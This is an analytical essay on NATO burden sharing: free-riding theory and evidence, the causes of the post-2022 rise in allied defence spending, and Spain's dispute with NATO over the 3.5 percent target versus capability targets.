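With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so most members have no reason to contribute. Hirshleifer found that underprovision tends to be worse than under the sum rule. Members could do better by jointly funding whichever of them is most likely to succeed. In the laboratory experiments reported in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989), the results strongly confirmed his theory for all three rules when players moved in turn. When players chose without seeing each other's decisions, they got only part of the way to the best outcome.

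Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's distinction to counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and argued that different rules can call for very different policies. Export controls on weapons materials, for example, look like a weakest-link good, because if nine countries refuse a buyer, the buyer can go to the tenth. Extra inspectors in the nine strict countries would do little to prevent that sale.

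### Low spending for other reasons

Some scholars doubt that low spenders are free-riding. Lanoszka (2015), in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, argues that a government takes a serious risk when it leaves its defence to allies, since they often break their promises. He offers two other explanations for low spending.

One reason allies free-ride is that their governments see little danger. Western Europe faced no urgent military threat after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it cut its armies and spent the money on social programmes. After Russia took Crimea in 2014, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian leaders were less alarmed than Polish ones, and less inclined to strengthen their forces.

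The other explanation is a division of labour, some of which the United States wanted. In the late 1950s West Germany, France and Italy began a joint project to build nuclear weapons. The United States later pressed its allies to give up such plans and offered them protection instead, so European dependence was partly American policy. NATO likewise asked the Baltic states to concentrate on emergency relief and cyber security instead of large standing armies.

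The first explanation fits Olson and Zeckhauser's model, in which a country that feels safe places a lower value on defence. In the worked example, the large ally buys ten units and the small one none, but the small ally would have bought only two if it had been alone. So eight units of the difference come from its lower valuation and two from free-riding. Comparing defence budgets, as politicians usually do, exaggerates free-riding because it counts all ten units as free-riding.

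Lanoszka's point about risk also fits, because the small ally would buy one unit itself if it believed it could count on only one unit of its partner's help. Free-riding requires trust in the partner, so it should decline as that trust does.

The division-of-labour argument is harder to accept as a general excuse. Defence spending correlates strongly with any meaningful measure of what a country's forces can do, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, so countries that spend little tend to contribute little in other ways too. A small state with excellent cyber specialists could still be an exception. Lanoszka also doubts that more conventional forces from weaker allies would have changed much when nuclear weapons were the deterrent. That is plausible for the 1950s, but from 1967 NATO's own strategy relied on those conventional forces.

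Researchers can separate free-riding from a low sense of threat only by looking at how an ally reacts when others change their spending. *Free-riding in alliances* (2014) compared allies' responses to American and Soviet military growth from 1956 to 1988. It found that most of the smaller allies free-rode, but that the smallest of them did so no more than the rest.

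## Has free-riding persisted, and what raised spending?

Most statistical studies find that NATO allies free-ride to some extent. Yet the European allies and Canada raised their defence spending by more than half in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so other motives can outweigh the incentive to free-ride.

### Do larger economies carry more of the burden?

The oldest test of free-riding is whether the allies with the largest economies also spend the largest shares of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 allies on both measures, using 1964 figures, and found a rank correlation of 0.49, which they judged statistically significant. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The pattern remained when they held income per person constant, so the large allies were not spending more simply because their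 citizens were richer.

The pattern faded soon afterwards. Sandler and Shimizu (2014), in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, report that later studies found significant correlations up to 1966 but almost none between 1967 and 1999. This fits NATO's switch in 1967 to a strategy that required more conventional forces. Sandler and Shimizu tested each year from 1999 to 2010, as their sample grew from 18 allies to 27, and found no significant correlation. The highest was 0.27 in 2010, when many of the poorer allies had just cut their budgets.

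With so few countries, only a strong correlation is statistically significant. Olson and Zeckhauser used a one-sided test, which looks only for a positive link and is easier to pass. On the two-sided test that Sandler and Shimizu appear to have used, their correlation of 0.49 among 14 countries would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The correlation did fall after the 1960s, but less abruptly than the switch from "significant" to "not significant" suggests.

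Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found the pattern again from 2011 to 2017 and called it clear evidence that small, poor allies were exploiting large, rich ones. The same test might well produce a different result today, because the three Baltic states, which have some of the smallest economies in the alliance, now spend a far larger share of GDP on defence than France or Italy.

Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer raise a more basic objection in *Free-riding in alliances*, which is that comparing levels of spending cannot show how much of the gap between allies comes from free-riding. The United States spent almost 7.5 percent of its GDP on defence between 1956 and 1988, while the other allies averaged 2.1 percent. But the United States had troops and interests all over the world, and would have outspent Denmark even if NATO had never existed.

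### Do allies pay in proportion to what they gain?

Sandler and Shimizu also compared each ally's share of NATO's total military spending with its estimated share of the benefits. They estimated the benefit share by averaging the ally's shares of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders, meaning coastlines and land borders with non-members. Some versions also included its share of terrorist attacks. Earlier studies had found that burdens and benefits roughly matched in most of the years they tested between 1965 and 1999. Sandler and Shimizu found that they no longer matched after 2002.

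The main reason was the United States, whose share of the spending rose from 55.5 percent in 1999 to 70.4 percent in 2010 with no clear rise in its share of the benefits. By 2010, only the United States and the United Kingdom paid more than their estimated benefit.

The estimate is crude, however. For 1999 it put Canada's share of NATO's benefits at 17 percent, second only to that of the United States, although Canada accounted for 2 percent of the spending. Most of that share must come from Canada's long coastline, which few people would consider a good measure of what the country gains from the alliance. American spending also rose during the war on terror, and Sandler and Shimizu accept that some of it served interests outside NATO.

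European governments sometimes reply that they contribute to security in other ways, such as foreign aid. Sandler and Shimizu tested this by adding aid and payments for UN peacekeeping to military spending. After allowing for differences such as income per person, they found that rich allies had been carrying a disproportionate share of this broader burden since 2004. Aid and peacekeeping therefore did not make up for low defence budgets across the alliance, though they may have done so for individual countries.

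Sandler and Shimizu partly blame the mismatch on NATO's expansion, which brought in countries with different abilities and priorities. Hillison disagrees in *Stepping Up Burden Sharing by NATO’s Newest Members*. After examining defence spending and troop contributions and interviewing NATO officials, he concluded that the new members were sharing burdens at a greater rate than the old ones. They were willing to join missions but often lacked the equipment or forces to do more.

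### What do allies do when others spend more?

Plümper and Neumayer looked at growth rates in defence spending instead of levels, because a country's worldwide interests affect the size of its budget more than how fast it grows. For each of 12 allies, they estimated how much its spending rose for every 1 percent of growth in American spending, and how much it rose for every 1 percent of growth in Soviet spending in years when the Soviet Union was outpacing the United States. They counted an ally as a free-rider if the two estimates added up to less than 1.

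Norway's total was about 0.5, Denmark's 0.4 and Britain's minus 0.4. Portugal, a dictatorship for most of the period, was the only ally that clearly passed, and the result for West Germany was inconclusive. Among allies other than Portugal, those close to a Warsaw Pact country free-rode less.

This is a strict definition. A government that raised its budget by half a percent for every 1 percent of American growth would count as a free-rider, whereas in Olson and Zeckhauser's simple model it would have cut its budget. The method also doesn't account for each country's starting level. As Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge, an ally with a very small army could pass the test by expanding it as fast as the United States expanded its own.

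Several recent studies estimate how NATO members, on average, change their spending in response to their allies' spending. These studies usually give more weight to spending by nearby allies, which are more likely to help in a war and tend to face the same threats. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, found widespread free-riding both over the full period and after the Cold War. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, also found free-riding when they combined military spending, foreign aid and peacekeeping.

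George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, divided defence budgets into categories and found that free-riding was greatest for equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. This is plausible, since a government can postpone buying a tank more easily than it can dismiss soldiers. The finding also supports NATO's decision to set a separate guideline for equipment.

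*A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2025) estimates the extent of free-riding using data on 27 allies from 1975 to 2021. If all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1 percent, the average ally cuts its own by only about 0.02 percent at first. Because defence budgets change slowly, the cut grows to between 0.21 and 0.31 percent after 15 years. Earlier studies that ignored this delay overstated the immediate effect about threefold and missed the larger long-term effect.

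The result held when Kuokštytė and Kuokštis excluded the United States and when they accounted for Russian spending. It also held when they accounted for American pressure, which they measured by how much countries contributed to the cost of hosting US forces.

On these estimates, if the rest of the alliance raised its spending by 10 percent, an ally with a $10 billion budget would end up spending roughly $210 million to $310 million a year less than it otherwise would. That is a much weaker response than in the simple model, where a small ally may stop contributing altogether. A government that felt threatened could easily increase its budget by far more than this.

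| Study | Years | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and Zeckhauser | 1964 | Whether larger economies spend a larger share of income | They do |
| Plümper and Neumayer | 1956–1988 | Response to American and Soviet growth | Most smaller allies free-ride, whatever their size |
| Sandler and Shimizu | 1999–2010 | Share of income, and burdens against benefits | No clear link with size; burdens and benefits diverge after 2002 |
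| Kim and Sandler (2020) | 2011–2017 | The same two questions | Larger economies carry more; burdens and benefits do not match |
| George and Sandler (2018) | 1968–2015 | Response to other allies' spending | Free-riding |
| Kim and Sandler (2024) | 1991–2020 | The same, including aid and peacekeeping | Free-riding |
| George and Sandler (2024) | 1991–2022 | The same, by type of spending | Free-riding, greatest for equipment |
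| Kuokštytė and Kuokštis | 1975–2021 | The same, with delayed effects | Free-riding, small at first and larger over 15 years |

Studies that compare how much allies spend reach different answers about free-riding for different decades, while all of these studies of how allies respond to each other's spending find it. Both results can be right, because a small ally may trim its budget when others spend more and still devote as large a share of its income to defence as a large ally does, if it has a dangerous neighbour or a war of its own to fight. None of the samples extends beyond 2022, so these studies cannot show whether free-riding has weakened during the recent rise in spending.

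### How fast spending rose

Between 2014 and 2022, the European allies and Canada increased their defence spending by 33 percent after inflation, or about 3.6 percent a year, according to CSIS. Between 2022 and 2025 they increased it by another 54 percent, or about 15.5 percent a year, roughly four times the earlier rate.

Every ally except Greece also raised its defence spending faster than inflation between 2022 and 2025. Germany added over $40 billion to its annual spending, Canada about $19 billion and Poland about $17 billion, in 2021 prices. Greece was already a heavy spender, which Sandler and Shimizu attribute to its rivalry with Turkey, and the war in Ukraine did not change that.

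The three likeliest causes are the pledge that allies made in Wales in 2014, Russia's attacks on Ukraine, and pressure from the United States.

### Did the Wales pledge work?

The pledge alone did not raise spending quickly. Pestrin (2025), in *NATO's 5% Target*, calculates that European allies took nine years on average to reach 2 percent, and some that reached it early later fell below it. Szymański (2025), in *NATO summit in The Hague*, notes that spending rose sharply only in the last two years of the ten-year period. By the end of 2024, 23 allies had reached the target.

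The late rush could be a response to the deadline or to the invasion of 2022, since either would explain its timing.

Becker (2024), in *Pledge and Forget?*, tried to isolate the pledge's effect by comparing Nordic countries. Denmark and Norway were allies in 2014 and made the pledge, while Finland and Sweden had not yet joined NATO. All four had reason to worry about Russia, so if spending rose more in the two allies, the pledge might explain the difference. Becker concluded that the pledge raised spending, especially on equipment, even though NATO could not enforce it. He argues that NATO lets allies influence one another's defence plans, in public and in private.

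The Nordic comparison is the best evidence that the pledge mattered, but it covers only four countries. Unlike their neighbours, Denmark and Norway also had capability targets from NATO's planners and faced pressure from the United States to spend more as allies. The comparison may therefore measure the effect of belonging to NATO after 2014, including the pledge, rather than the effect of the pledge alone.

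Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck ask why countries with such different locations and fears agreed to the pledge and largely kept it. They draw on a theory of environmental agreements, in which a government's willingness to cooperate depends on how exposed it is to the problem and how much it would cost to comply. On this view, a pledge most affects countries that already have good reasons to act.

### Did Russia cause the rise?

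Distance from Russia explains much of why some allies raised their defence spending so much more than others. The pledge cannot explain the difference, because all the allies made the same one. Between 2014 and 2022, Latvia and Lithuania more than doubled their defence spending as a share of GDP, while France's and Belgium's shares rose much less. Plümper and Neumayer found a similar pattern in the Cold War, when allies closer to Moscow free-rode less.

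Being close to Russia was not enough by itself to keep defence spending high. In 2010 Latvia spent 1.15 percent of GDP on defence and Lithuania 1.19 percent, according to Sandler and Shimizu. Latvia had spent 2.63 percent a year earlier. At the time, Russia had not yet seized Crimea, and many governments were cutting their budgets after the financial crisis.

The strongest evidence that Russia's actions raised spending is that it grew faster after 2022 across almost the whole alliance. Canada's increase is harder to explain this way. Canada has no land border with Russia, yet it added more to its annual spending than Poland did, though its economy is much larger.

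### Did American pressure cause it?

Pressure on allies to spend more has often failed. In 2011, Robert Gates, the departing US defence secretary, called it "unacceptable" that some allies were willing to bear the alliance's burdens while others only enjoyed its benefits. Three years later, most allies still spent less than 2 percent of GDP on defence.

The dates do not support simply crediting President Trump with the recent increase, as many people do. His first term fell within the period of slow growth from 2014 to 2022, and 23 allies had reached 2 percent before he returned to office in January 2025. Aris (2026), in *All Nato members reach 2% GDP defence spending for the first time*, nonetheless writes that almost everybody ignored the Wales pledge until Trump changed that.

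The growth rates suggest that Trump may have added to a rise that was already under way. The European allies and Canada raised their spending by nearly 20 percent in 2025, which means they must have raised it by about 28 percent over the previous two years, or 13 percent a year. Some of the extra growth in 2025 probably came from budgets governments had planned before he took office.

Trump's influence on the new 5 percent target is much clearer. Szymański describes the target as a response to Trump's demands, which the allies then adjusted to fit their finances and NATO's military plans. The Baltic states wanted to reach it by 2030 and Secretary General Mark Rutte first proposed 2032, but most allies preferred 2035.

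### Why the causes are hard to separate

Each new pledge coincided with a new threat or new pressure. The Wales pledge followed Russia's seizure of Crimea, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two years before the pledge's deadline. The Hague commitment came five months after Trump returned to office, while the war was still going on. Every ally faced the pledges, the threat and the pressure together, and 31 countries are too few to separate their effects statistically.

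The causes also affect one another. If the United States threatens to do less for Europe's defence, Russia becomes more dangerous to Europe, and a government that then raises its defence budget is responding to both. The Russian threat also makes it easier for a government to justify a spending pledge to its voters. The evidence suggests that Russia's actions explain most of the timing of the increases and much of the difference between countries, while the pledge and American pressure gave governments a target and a deadline. It does not show what percentage of the increase each cause produced.

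### Which allies lagged, and why

Eight allies missed the 2 percent target in 2024, the deadline year, as the NATO Association of Canada's *NATO’s Defence Spending Surge Is a Smart Move* points out. By NATO's estimates at the time, they were Belgium, Canada, Croatia, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain. Four of them (Belgium, Canada, Luxembourg and Spain) had also spent less than 1.5 percent of GDP in every year from 1999 to 2010, according to the data in Sandler and Shimizu.

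Pestrin attributes part of the delay after 2014 to disagreement about Russia, since governments felt vulnerable to different threats. None of the eight is close to the fighting in Ukraine, and only Canada, which faces Russia across the Arctic, comes near to being its neighbour.

The economic trouble that the Atlantic Council stresses cannot explain why Belgium spent only 1.13 percent of GDP on defence in 2007, before the financial crisis. Governments did face real difficulties later. The eurozone's economy shrank by 6.2 percent in the pandemic year of 2020, and higher interest rates then made borrowing more expensive for indebted governments.

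Debt also explains only part of the difference in spending. Public debt exceeds 100 percent of GDP in Belgium, Italy and Spain, but is only about 26 percent in Luxembourg. Greece has the highest debt relative to GDP of any European ally, at about 150 percent in 2024, yet is one of the alliance's highest spenders. Debt seems to limit defence spending less when governments feel threatened.

### What this means for 2035

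The same differences are already affecting progress towards 3.5 percent. Gulf Times' *Nato defence push already strains Europe’s budgets* (2026) places Germany and most of the Nordic and eastern allies in one camp, and several large countries that are struggling to keep up in another. Germany has exempted defence from its strict borrowing limits and plans to double defence spending to over €200 billion by 2030.

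The other large economies face a mixture of financial and political obstacles:

- Britain announced an extra £15 billion for defence in mid-2026 but had not found the money for a third of it. The plan also gave no date for reaching 3 percent of GDP.
- France plans to reach 2.5 percent by the end of the decade while reducing its budget deficit, and it holds a presidential election in 2027.
- Italy plans to raise core and defence-related spending together to 2.8 percent in 2026. Higher military spending is unpopular with many voters, so most of the increase will come from domestic security, such as policing.
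- Spain refuses to go above 2.1 percent.

If France keeps to its plan, it will have to add a full percentage point of GDP between 2030 and 2035, twice what it intends to add in the years before. That would repeat what happened in the decade after the Wales pledge, when governments left most of the increase until the end. It would be harder this time, because the remaining increase is larger and several of these countries are deeper in debt.

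Governments cannot count on defence spending to pay for itself through economic growth. Pestrin cites estimates that each extra pound of government spending usually raises national income by 50 to 80 pence. Where public debt exceeds 60 percent of GDP, as it does in half of the European allies, the gain may be zero or negative. The most indebted governments will probably have to raise taxes or cut other spending eventually.

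A senior NATO official told Reuters before the Ankara summit that an ally that keeps "bumping along at 2%" is not on the credible path its annual plans must show. Pestrin doubts that a deadline ten years away will raise spending much before the 2029 review, and sees a moderate risk that governments will lose momentum if a ceasefire in Ukraine lasts.

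## Should contributions be counted in money or in capabilities?

NATO measures its members' contributions by the share of GDP they spend on defence and by the forces they can provide. An ally can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, and since 2025 Spain has argued that only the forces should count.

Defence spending as a share of GDP is public and easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether the money has produced forces that can fight. An ally at 3 percent whose tanks lack crews or ammunition may be able to send less than an ally at 2 percent with a brigade that could leave within days.

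A capability target describes what NATO's commanders want, such as an armoured brigade ready by a given year. However, NATO does not publish each country's targets, so voters and researchers cannot check whether a government has met them. The targets also have no common unit. If one ally lacks a submarine and another lacks two field hospitals, it is hard to say which is further behind. Because a new frigate can take ten years to build, it may take that long to find out whether a government kept its promise to provide one.

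### How NATO sets capability targets

The NATO Defence Planning Process takes four years and has five steps, according to NATO (2025).

1. **Political guidance.** The allies agree on how many operations they want to be able to carry out, how large and of what kind.
2. **Requirements.** NATO's two strategic commands work out what forces those operations need. The result is a single list for the whole alliance, the Minimum Capability Requirements.
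3. **Targets.** Planners divide the list into a package for each ally. They aim for "fair burden-sharing" and a "reasonable challenge", but NATO gives no formula for either. The allies examine the packages together, and defence ministers adopt them.
4. **Implementation.** NATO helps allies meet their targets, for example by organising multinational projects. This work never stops.
5. **Review.** Every two years, each ally completes a survey about its forces, plans and budget. NATO staff then assess each country, and the strategic commands state how its plans affect the ability of NATO's top commander in Europe to carry out his missions.

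Suppose the operations require 100 air defence batteries and the allies have 70. In the second step, NATO lists all 100 batteries, and in the third it decides which countries should provide the missing 30. If Italy's package includes four of them, NATO checks during the review whether Italy has ordered them, budgeted for them and started to train the crews.

An ally cannot veto its own targets. The allies decide on each ally's package of targets by "consensus minus one", so a package is adopted if every other government agrees. They examine the country assessments in the same way. This is stricter than the rule for common funding, which any single ally can block.

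But NATO cannot force an ally to meet the targets it is given. Lapsley and Vandier (2025), senior NATO officials who help run the process, acknowledge in *Why NATO’s Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance* that the alliance cannot make members raise taxes, spend on defence or conscript their citizens.

They describe the planning cycle that ended in June 2025 as very different from earlier ones. For thirty years NATO had asked its members to keep heavy forces for collective defence while sending lighter ones on missions abroad. The new targets follow from specific plans for defending allied territory and add up to about a third more frontline capability than the allies had. According to NATO, the most urgent needs include air and missile defences, long-range weapons, better logistics and larger army formations.

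The planners also care less than before about how an ally meets a target. NATO's template for an armoured brigade might specify a certain number of tanks and guns, but the planners can accept a different mix with more drones if the ally shows through NATO's computer models that it would do the same job. This is sensible when technology changes quickly, but it makes capabilities even harder for outsiders to compare, because they can no longer just count tanks.

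### Spain's claim that 2.1 percent is enough

Spain accepted its capability targets in 2025 but rejected the spending target. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said that experts in the armed forces had calculated that acquiring and maintaining everything NATO had asked for would cost 2.1 percent of GDP, "no more, no less", while NATO's figure is 3.5 percent.

Spain's government puts its 2026 defence budget at €35.4 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about €1.77 trillion. On that basis, 2.1 percent would be about €37 billion a year and 3.5 percent about €62 billion. The difference of €25 billion is about 70 percent of the 2026 budget. Neither side appears to have published its calculation.

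Sánchez gave two kinds of reasons, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez's speech following the agreement reached between Spain and NATO* (2025), a summary from the prime minister's office. One was that costs differ. He said soldiers in some allied countries earn three times as much as in others, and some countries can buy or produce equipment for half what it costs elsewhere.

His other argument was that Spain could not afford 5 percent without damaging its welfare state. He said that moving from 2 to 5 percent by 2035 would cost an extra €350 billion, and that the government would have to raise taxes by about €3,000 per worker each year, cut pensions by 40 percent or make cuts of similar size elsewhere. This may be a good reason to refuse the target, but it does not show whether 2.1 percent would pay for the forces.

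*Spain in NATO* (Government of Spain, 2026), a report for the Ankara summit, raises the government's estimate of the cost to about €600 billion over ten years, or more than €780 billion with broader security spending. Raising spending to 5 percent in ten equal yearly steps would cost about €290 billion extra if Spain's economy did not grow, so the 2025 figure is plausible once growth is included. Jumping to 5 percent immediately would cost about €530 billion without growth. The newer estimates therefore seem to assume a much faster increase than the Hague commitment requires.

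### The letters of June 2025

NATO makes decisions by consensus, so Spain could have blocked the Hague declaration. On 19 June 2025, five days before the summit, Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez wrote to Secretary General Mark Rutte that Spain could not commit to a specific share of GDP. He called the 5 percent target "unreasonable and counterproductive", as De La Feld (2025) reported for the news site Eunews.

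Rutte (2025) replied on 22 June that he understood Spain to be "convinced" it could meet its capability targets for less. He confirmed that the summit agreement would give Spain "flexibility to determine its own sovereign path" towards those targets and to decide what share of GDP it needed to spend each year. He added that the allies would review the plan in 2029.

Sánchez (2025) replied the same day that Spain would accept the declaration on the understanding that this committed it to meeting its capability targets "on time and in full regardless of the share of GDP that it entails".

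The two men immediately described this exchange differently. Sánchez announced on television that Spain had an agreement to spend 2.1 percent. Rutte said the next day that NATO had no side deals or exceptions and was convinced that Spain would need to spend 3.5 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *New spending standard applies to Spain, too, says Rutte*. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that NATO diplomats also disputed that Spain had won an exception.

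Rutte's letter gives each of them some support. It never mentions 2.1 percent or endorses the Spanish calculation. But if Spain may decide for itself what share of GDP it needs to spend, it can hardly also be obliged to reach 3.5 percent. In practice Spain obtained an exemption from the spending target in return for an unusually firm promise about capabilities, so it cannot excuse a shortfall by saying that the forces cost more than expected.

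### Is Spain meeting its targets?

Spain did raise its defence spending quickly, from about 1.4 percent of GDP in 2024 to 2 percent in 2025, and Rutte praised the increase at length in March 2026. Asked about Spain's ceiling, he called the Hague outcome an "agreement to disagree" and said that the "future will tell who is right. I think I am", according to a NATO transcript. He gave the Spanish figure as 2.2 percent.

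The Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) reported in December that NATO never believed Spain's calculation and would assess its plans in 2026. Sánchez later said in Ankara that NATO's Defence Policy and Planning Committee had concluded in June that Spain had met its capability targets for 2026 and ranked seventh among the 32 allies (La Moncloa, *Press conference by the President of the Government of Spain, Pedro Sánchez*, 2026).

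The timing is plausible, since ministers normally endorse NATO's capability report in June of even-numbered years. Spain could not veto its own assessment, so a good result would be some evidence of what it contributes. But NATO has not published the assessment, so outsiders cannot see how it calculated the ranking or which targets Spain missed.

A good result in 2026 is also weak evidence about 2035, because the ministers adopted the new targets only a year earlier and most of the forces required will take much longer to build. Spain's rearmament plan includes 35 large modernisation programmes that run until 2042. If 2.1 percent is too little, the shortage will probably appear in the 2030s, when Spain has to pay for these programmes while maintaining and crewing what it has already bought.

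Independent analysts accept that Spain is modernising its forces but doubt it is buying what NATO needs most. Alberto Bueno, a political scientist at the University of Granada, told Soler (*Madrid’s military mathematics*, 2026) that the country lacks a long-term plan for deterrence, whatever percentage it spends. Guillem Colom of Pablo de Olavide University thinks Spain has mostly continued its existing programmes and may end up only partly in line with NATO's most urgent requirements. Juan Ignacio Zoido, a Spanish opposition member of the European Parliament, listed gaps in missile defence, drones and cyber capabilities. He has a political interest in finding fault, but missile defence is also at the top of NATO's list.

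Neither side had moved by the end of July 2026. On the eve of the Ankara summit, Rutte demanded "clear, concrete and credible plans" from all allies (The Pioneer, *Rutte demands credible NATO defence spending plans*, 2026). The Spanish government thought he was trying to please President Trump, the public broadcaster RTVE reported in *El Gobierno reivindica su inversión en Defensa* (2026). The Polish site Defence24 saw Spain's summit report as an attempt to move the whole debate from percentages to capabilities. Bueno expects the first real test to be the 2029 review.

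### Denmark, Greece and the value of deployments

Denmark made a similar argument long before Spain did. It spent well under 2 percent of GDP on defence in 2014, but it had lost more than 40 soldiers in Afghanistan, or over seven per million inhabitants. Danish governments could reasonably say that an ally sending soldiers into combat contributes more than one keeping a larger army at home.

Greece, by contrast, was one of only three allies above 2 percent in 2014, but most of its defence budget went on personnel, and it kept a large army mainly because of its rivalry with Turkey. Measured by spending, Greece was a success and Denmark a failure, although Denmark was more useful to NATO commanders who needed troops for Afghanistan.

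Deployments are an incomplete measure because they show how a country uses its forces but not how many it has in reserve. An army can keep a battalion abroad for years and have no brigade ready for a major war. Denmark's argument was strongest when NATO's main work was in places like Afghanistan. Now that the alliance wants heavy forces to defend its own territory, experience abroad counts for less. Denmark seems to have accepted this, since its military spending as a share of GDP more than doubled between 2014 and 2024.

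Spain also points to the roughly 3,000 troops it has on NATO missions. Sánchez called this the third-largest contribution in the alliance, while his government's report calls it the third-largest among European countries. The contribution is valuable either way, but Spain should rank high on any list of totals because it has one of the largest economies in NATO.

### Pensions, bridges and railways

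Some of what counts as defence spending, most clearly pensions, adds nothing to an ally's present strength. If an ally spends 2 percent of GDP on defence and a fifth of that goes on pensions, it spends only 1.6 percent of GDP on the forces it has today.

There is still a case for including pensions, since they are part of what it costs to employ a soldier. Leaving them out would understate the cost of an army that offers low pay and a generous pension, compared with one that offers high pay and a small pension. But counting pensions also gives an ally with many pensioners from a large Cold War army credit for soldiers who left long ago.

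The 1.5 percent for defence-related spending is much easier to inflate. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025) points out that the declaration has no definitions, list of eligible categories, reporting standards or oversight mechanism for it. Governments may therefore be tempted to relabel existing civilian projects as defence-related.

Italy considered counting the planned Strait of Messina bridge, which would connect Sicily to the mainland, as security spending. An army could use the bridge, but Italy had planned it for years for civilian traffic. Counting it would have raised reported spending without changing what Italy built.

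The Atlantic Council proposes a rule that would deal with most such cases. Governments could count the cost of making civilian infrastructure suitable for military use, such as strengthening a bridge to carry heavy armoured vehicles, but not the whole cost of a new high-speed railway. Suppose a line costs €10 billion and would have cost €9.6 billion without stronger bridges and longer loading platforms for military trains. The government could count the €400 million difference. Someone would have to check the €9.6 billion estimate, because the government could count more if it set that figure too low.

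Defence budgets also mix military and civilian spending. Spain's 2025 rearmament plan added about €10.5 billion, of which only about €2 billion went to defence and deterrence equipment. Another €1.75 billion went to emergency management, which included aid to Ukraine and support for other ministries on emergencies and the ecological transition. NATO does not count civil defence, but it counts spending on armed forces that also help in floods and fires. It kept Spain at 2 percent when it corrected other allies' figures in July 2026, so it presumably accepted most of what Spain had reported.

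### Does aid to Ukraine count?

The Hague declaration lets allies count direct aid to Ukraine, but NATO's definition of core spending excludes it. The aid therefore most likely belongs in the 1.5 percent category, though NATO's texts are not explicit about this. A reporter asked Rutte about this in June 2025, noting that a country could not count the same aid in both categories. Rutte declined to go into detail before the allies had consulted each other, according to NATO's transcript.

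Whether military aid to Ukraine counts as core defence spending matters most to the biggest donors. The Washington think tank CEPA calculated that the seven largest, all Nordic or Baltic, gave military aid worth an average of 0.38 percent of GDP a year during the first three years of the war. If that aid counted toward the 3.5 percent core target, a country giving the average amount would need to spend only 3.12 percent on its own forces. If it counted toward the 1.5 percent target for related spending, the country would still have to spend the full 3.5 percent on core defence.

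Counting the aid as core spending would have added $61.6 billion to the allies' total in 2024 and lifted five countries over the old 2 percent target, according to CEPA. It would also have helped some allies much more than others, because about half of them gave less than 0.1 percent of GDP. Spain says it gave more than €1 billion in 2025 and was the eighth-largest donor in NATO. But that was only about 0.06 percent of its GDP, compared with the NATO average of 0.16 percent that CEPA found for the first three years.

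The aid is included for a good reason, to avoid penalising governments for helping Ukraine instead of spending the money at home. CEPA is concerned that including it could make long-term defence spending look higher than it is, especially if the aid ends with the war. Aid is also where money and capability differ most. A government that gives Ukraine twenty howitzers contributes to European security, but it has twenty fewer to meet its own NATO targets until it buys replacements. The money for those replacements counts as core spending anyway, because they are for its own army.

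### What the same money buys

NATO converts national budgets into dollars at market exchange rates. This makes an ally with low wages and prices look weaker than it is, because a dollar buys more there. Economists correct for this by comparing spending at *purchasing power parity*, which means valuing everything at one country's prices.

Two imaginary allies show how much this can matter. Ally A spends $30 billion and Ally B spends $20 billion. Each devotes 40 percent of its budget to pay, 30 percent to equipment made at home and 30 percent to imported weapons. Based on the differences Sánchez mentioned, soldiers in B earn a third as much as those in A, and equipment made in B costs half as much. Imported weapons cost both the same.

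| | Ally A | Ally B at exchange rates | Ally B at A's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $12 billion | $8 billion | $24 billion |
| Equipment made at home | $9 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Imported weapons | $9 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $30 billion | $20 billion | $42 billion |

B spends a third less than A in dollars but obtains 40 percent more. Most of its advantage is in soldiers, and it has fewer imported missiles and aircraft than A. A country that relied more on imports would gain less from the correction.

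The correction could also close the gap between the United States and the other allies. In 2026 the United States will spend about $850 billion and the other allies together about $634 billion, in 2021 prices. If the same forces cost on average a quarter less in Europe and Canada than in the United States, the two sides would be level, and the American share of the total would fall from 57 to 50 percent. If they cost only 10 percent less, the American share would be about 55 percent.

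This correction hardly changes shares of GDP. If prices in Spain are lower, the adjustment raises both its defence budget and its GDP, so the percentage stays the same. Soldiers' pay is also usually lower in poorer countries, so a poorer country that spends 3.5 percent of its GDP may get about as many soldiers per inhabitant as a richer country that spends the same share.

Sánchez's point about costs can still be right if NATO gives Spain a package of fixed size based on its GDP at market exchange rates, because Spain could then provide it for less than a country with higher costs. But to do for 2.1 percent of GDP what another ally of the same size needs 3.5 percent to do, Spain would need costs 40 percent lower across the whole package, including imported weapons. That is hard to believe of a country richer than Poland or Romania. Lower costs could explain why Spain needs somewhat less than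 3.5 percent, but probably not why it would need only 2.1 percent.

Three months before the Hague summit, Lapsley and Vandier wrote that the new requirements would push most allies towards spending more than 3 percent of GDP. Their estimate doesn't cover every ally and is less exact than 3.5 percent, and both officials work for NATO and favour higher spending. It still suggests that the planners had a figure far above 2.1 percent in mind before the allies settled on a political target.

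### Why keep a cash target?

A cash target is useful mainly because governments find it hard to dispute whether they met it. When NATO compared the 2025 estimates with actual spending, it found that three allies had missed 2 percent, and everyone could see by how much. If the allies had promised only capabilities, each government could have said it was on schedule without the public being able to check.

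If every ally followed Spain's example, each would estimate for itself what its targets cost. Finance ministers would have a reason to prefer low estimates, and NATO might not learn until the 2030s that the estimates were too low. Budgets show a shortfall earlier, because a government that has not set aside money for an air defence battery will not have one, even if the battery is in its plans.

A cash target also makes it easier to agree on ambitious capability targets. If an ally's only obligation were to meet its capability targets, it could save money by arguing for lower ones, and allies with the same interest could support each other. An ally that has to spend 3.5 percent of GDP anyway saves much less from lower targets.

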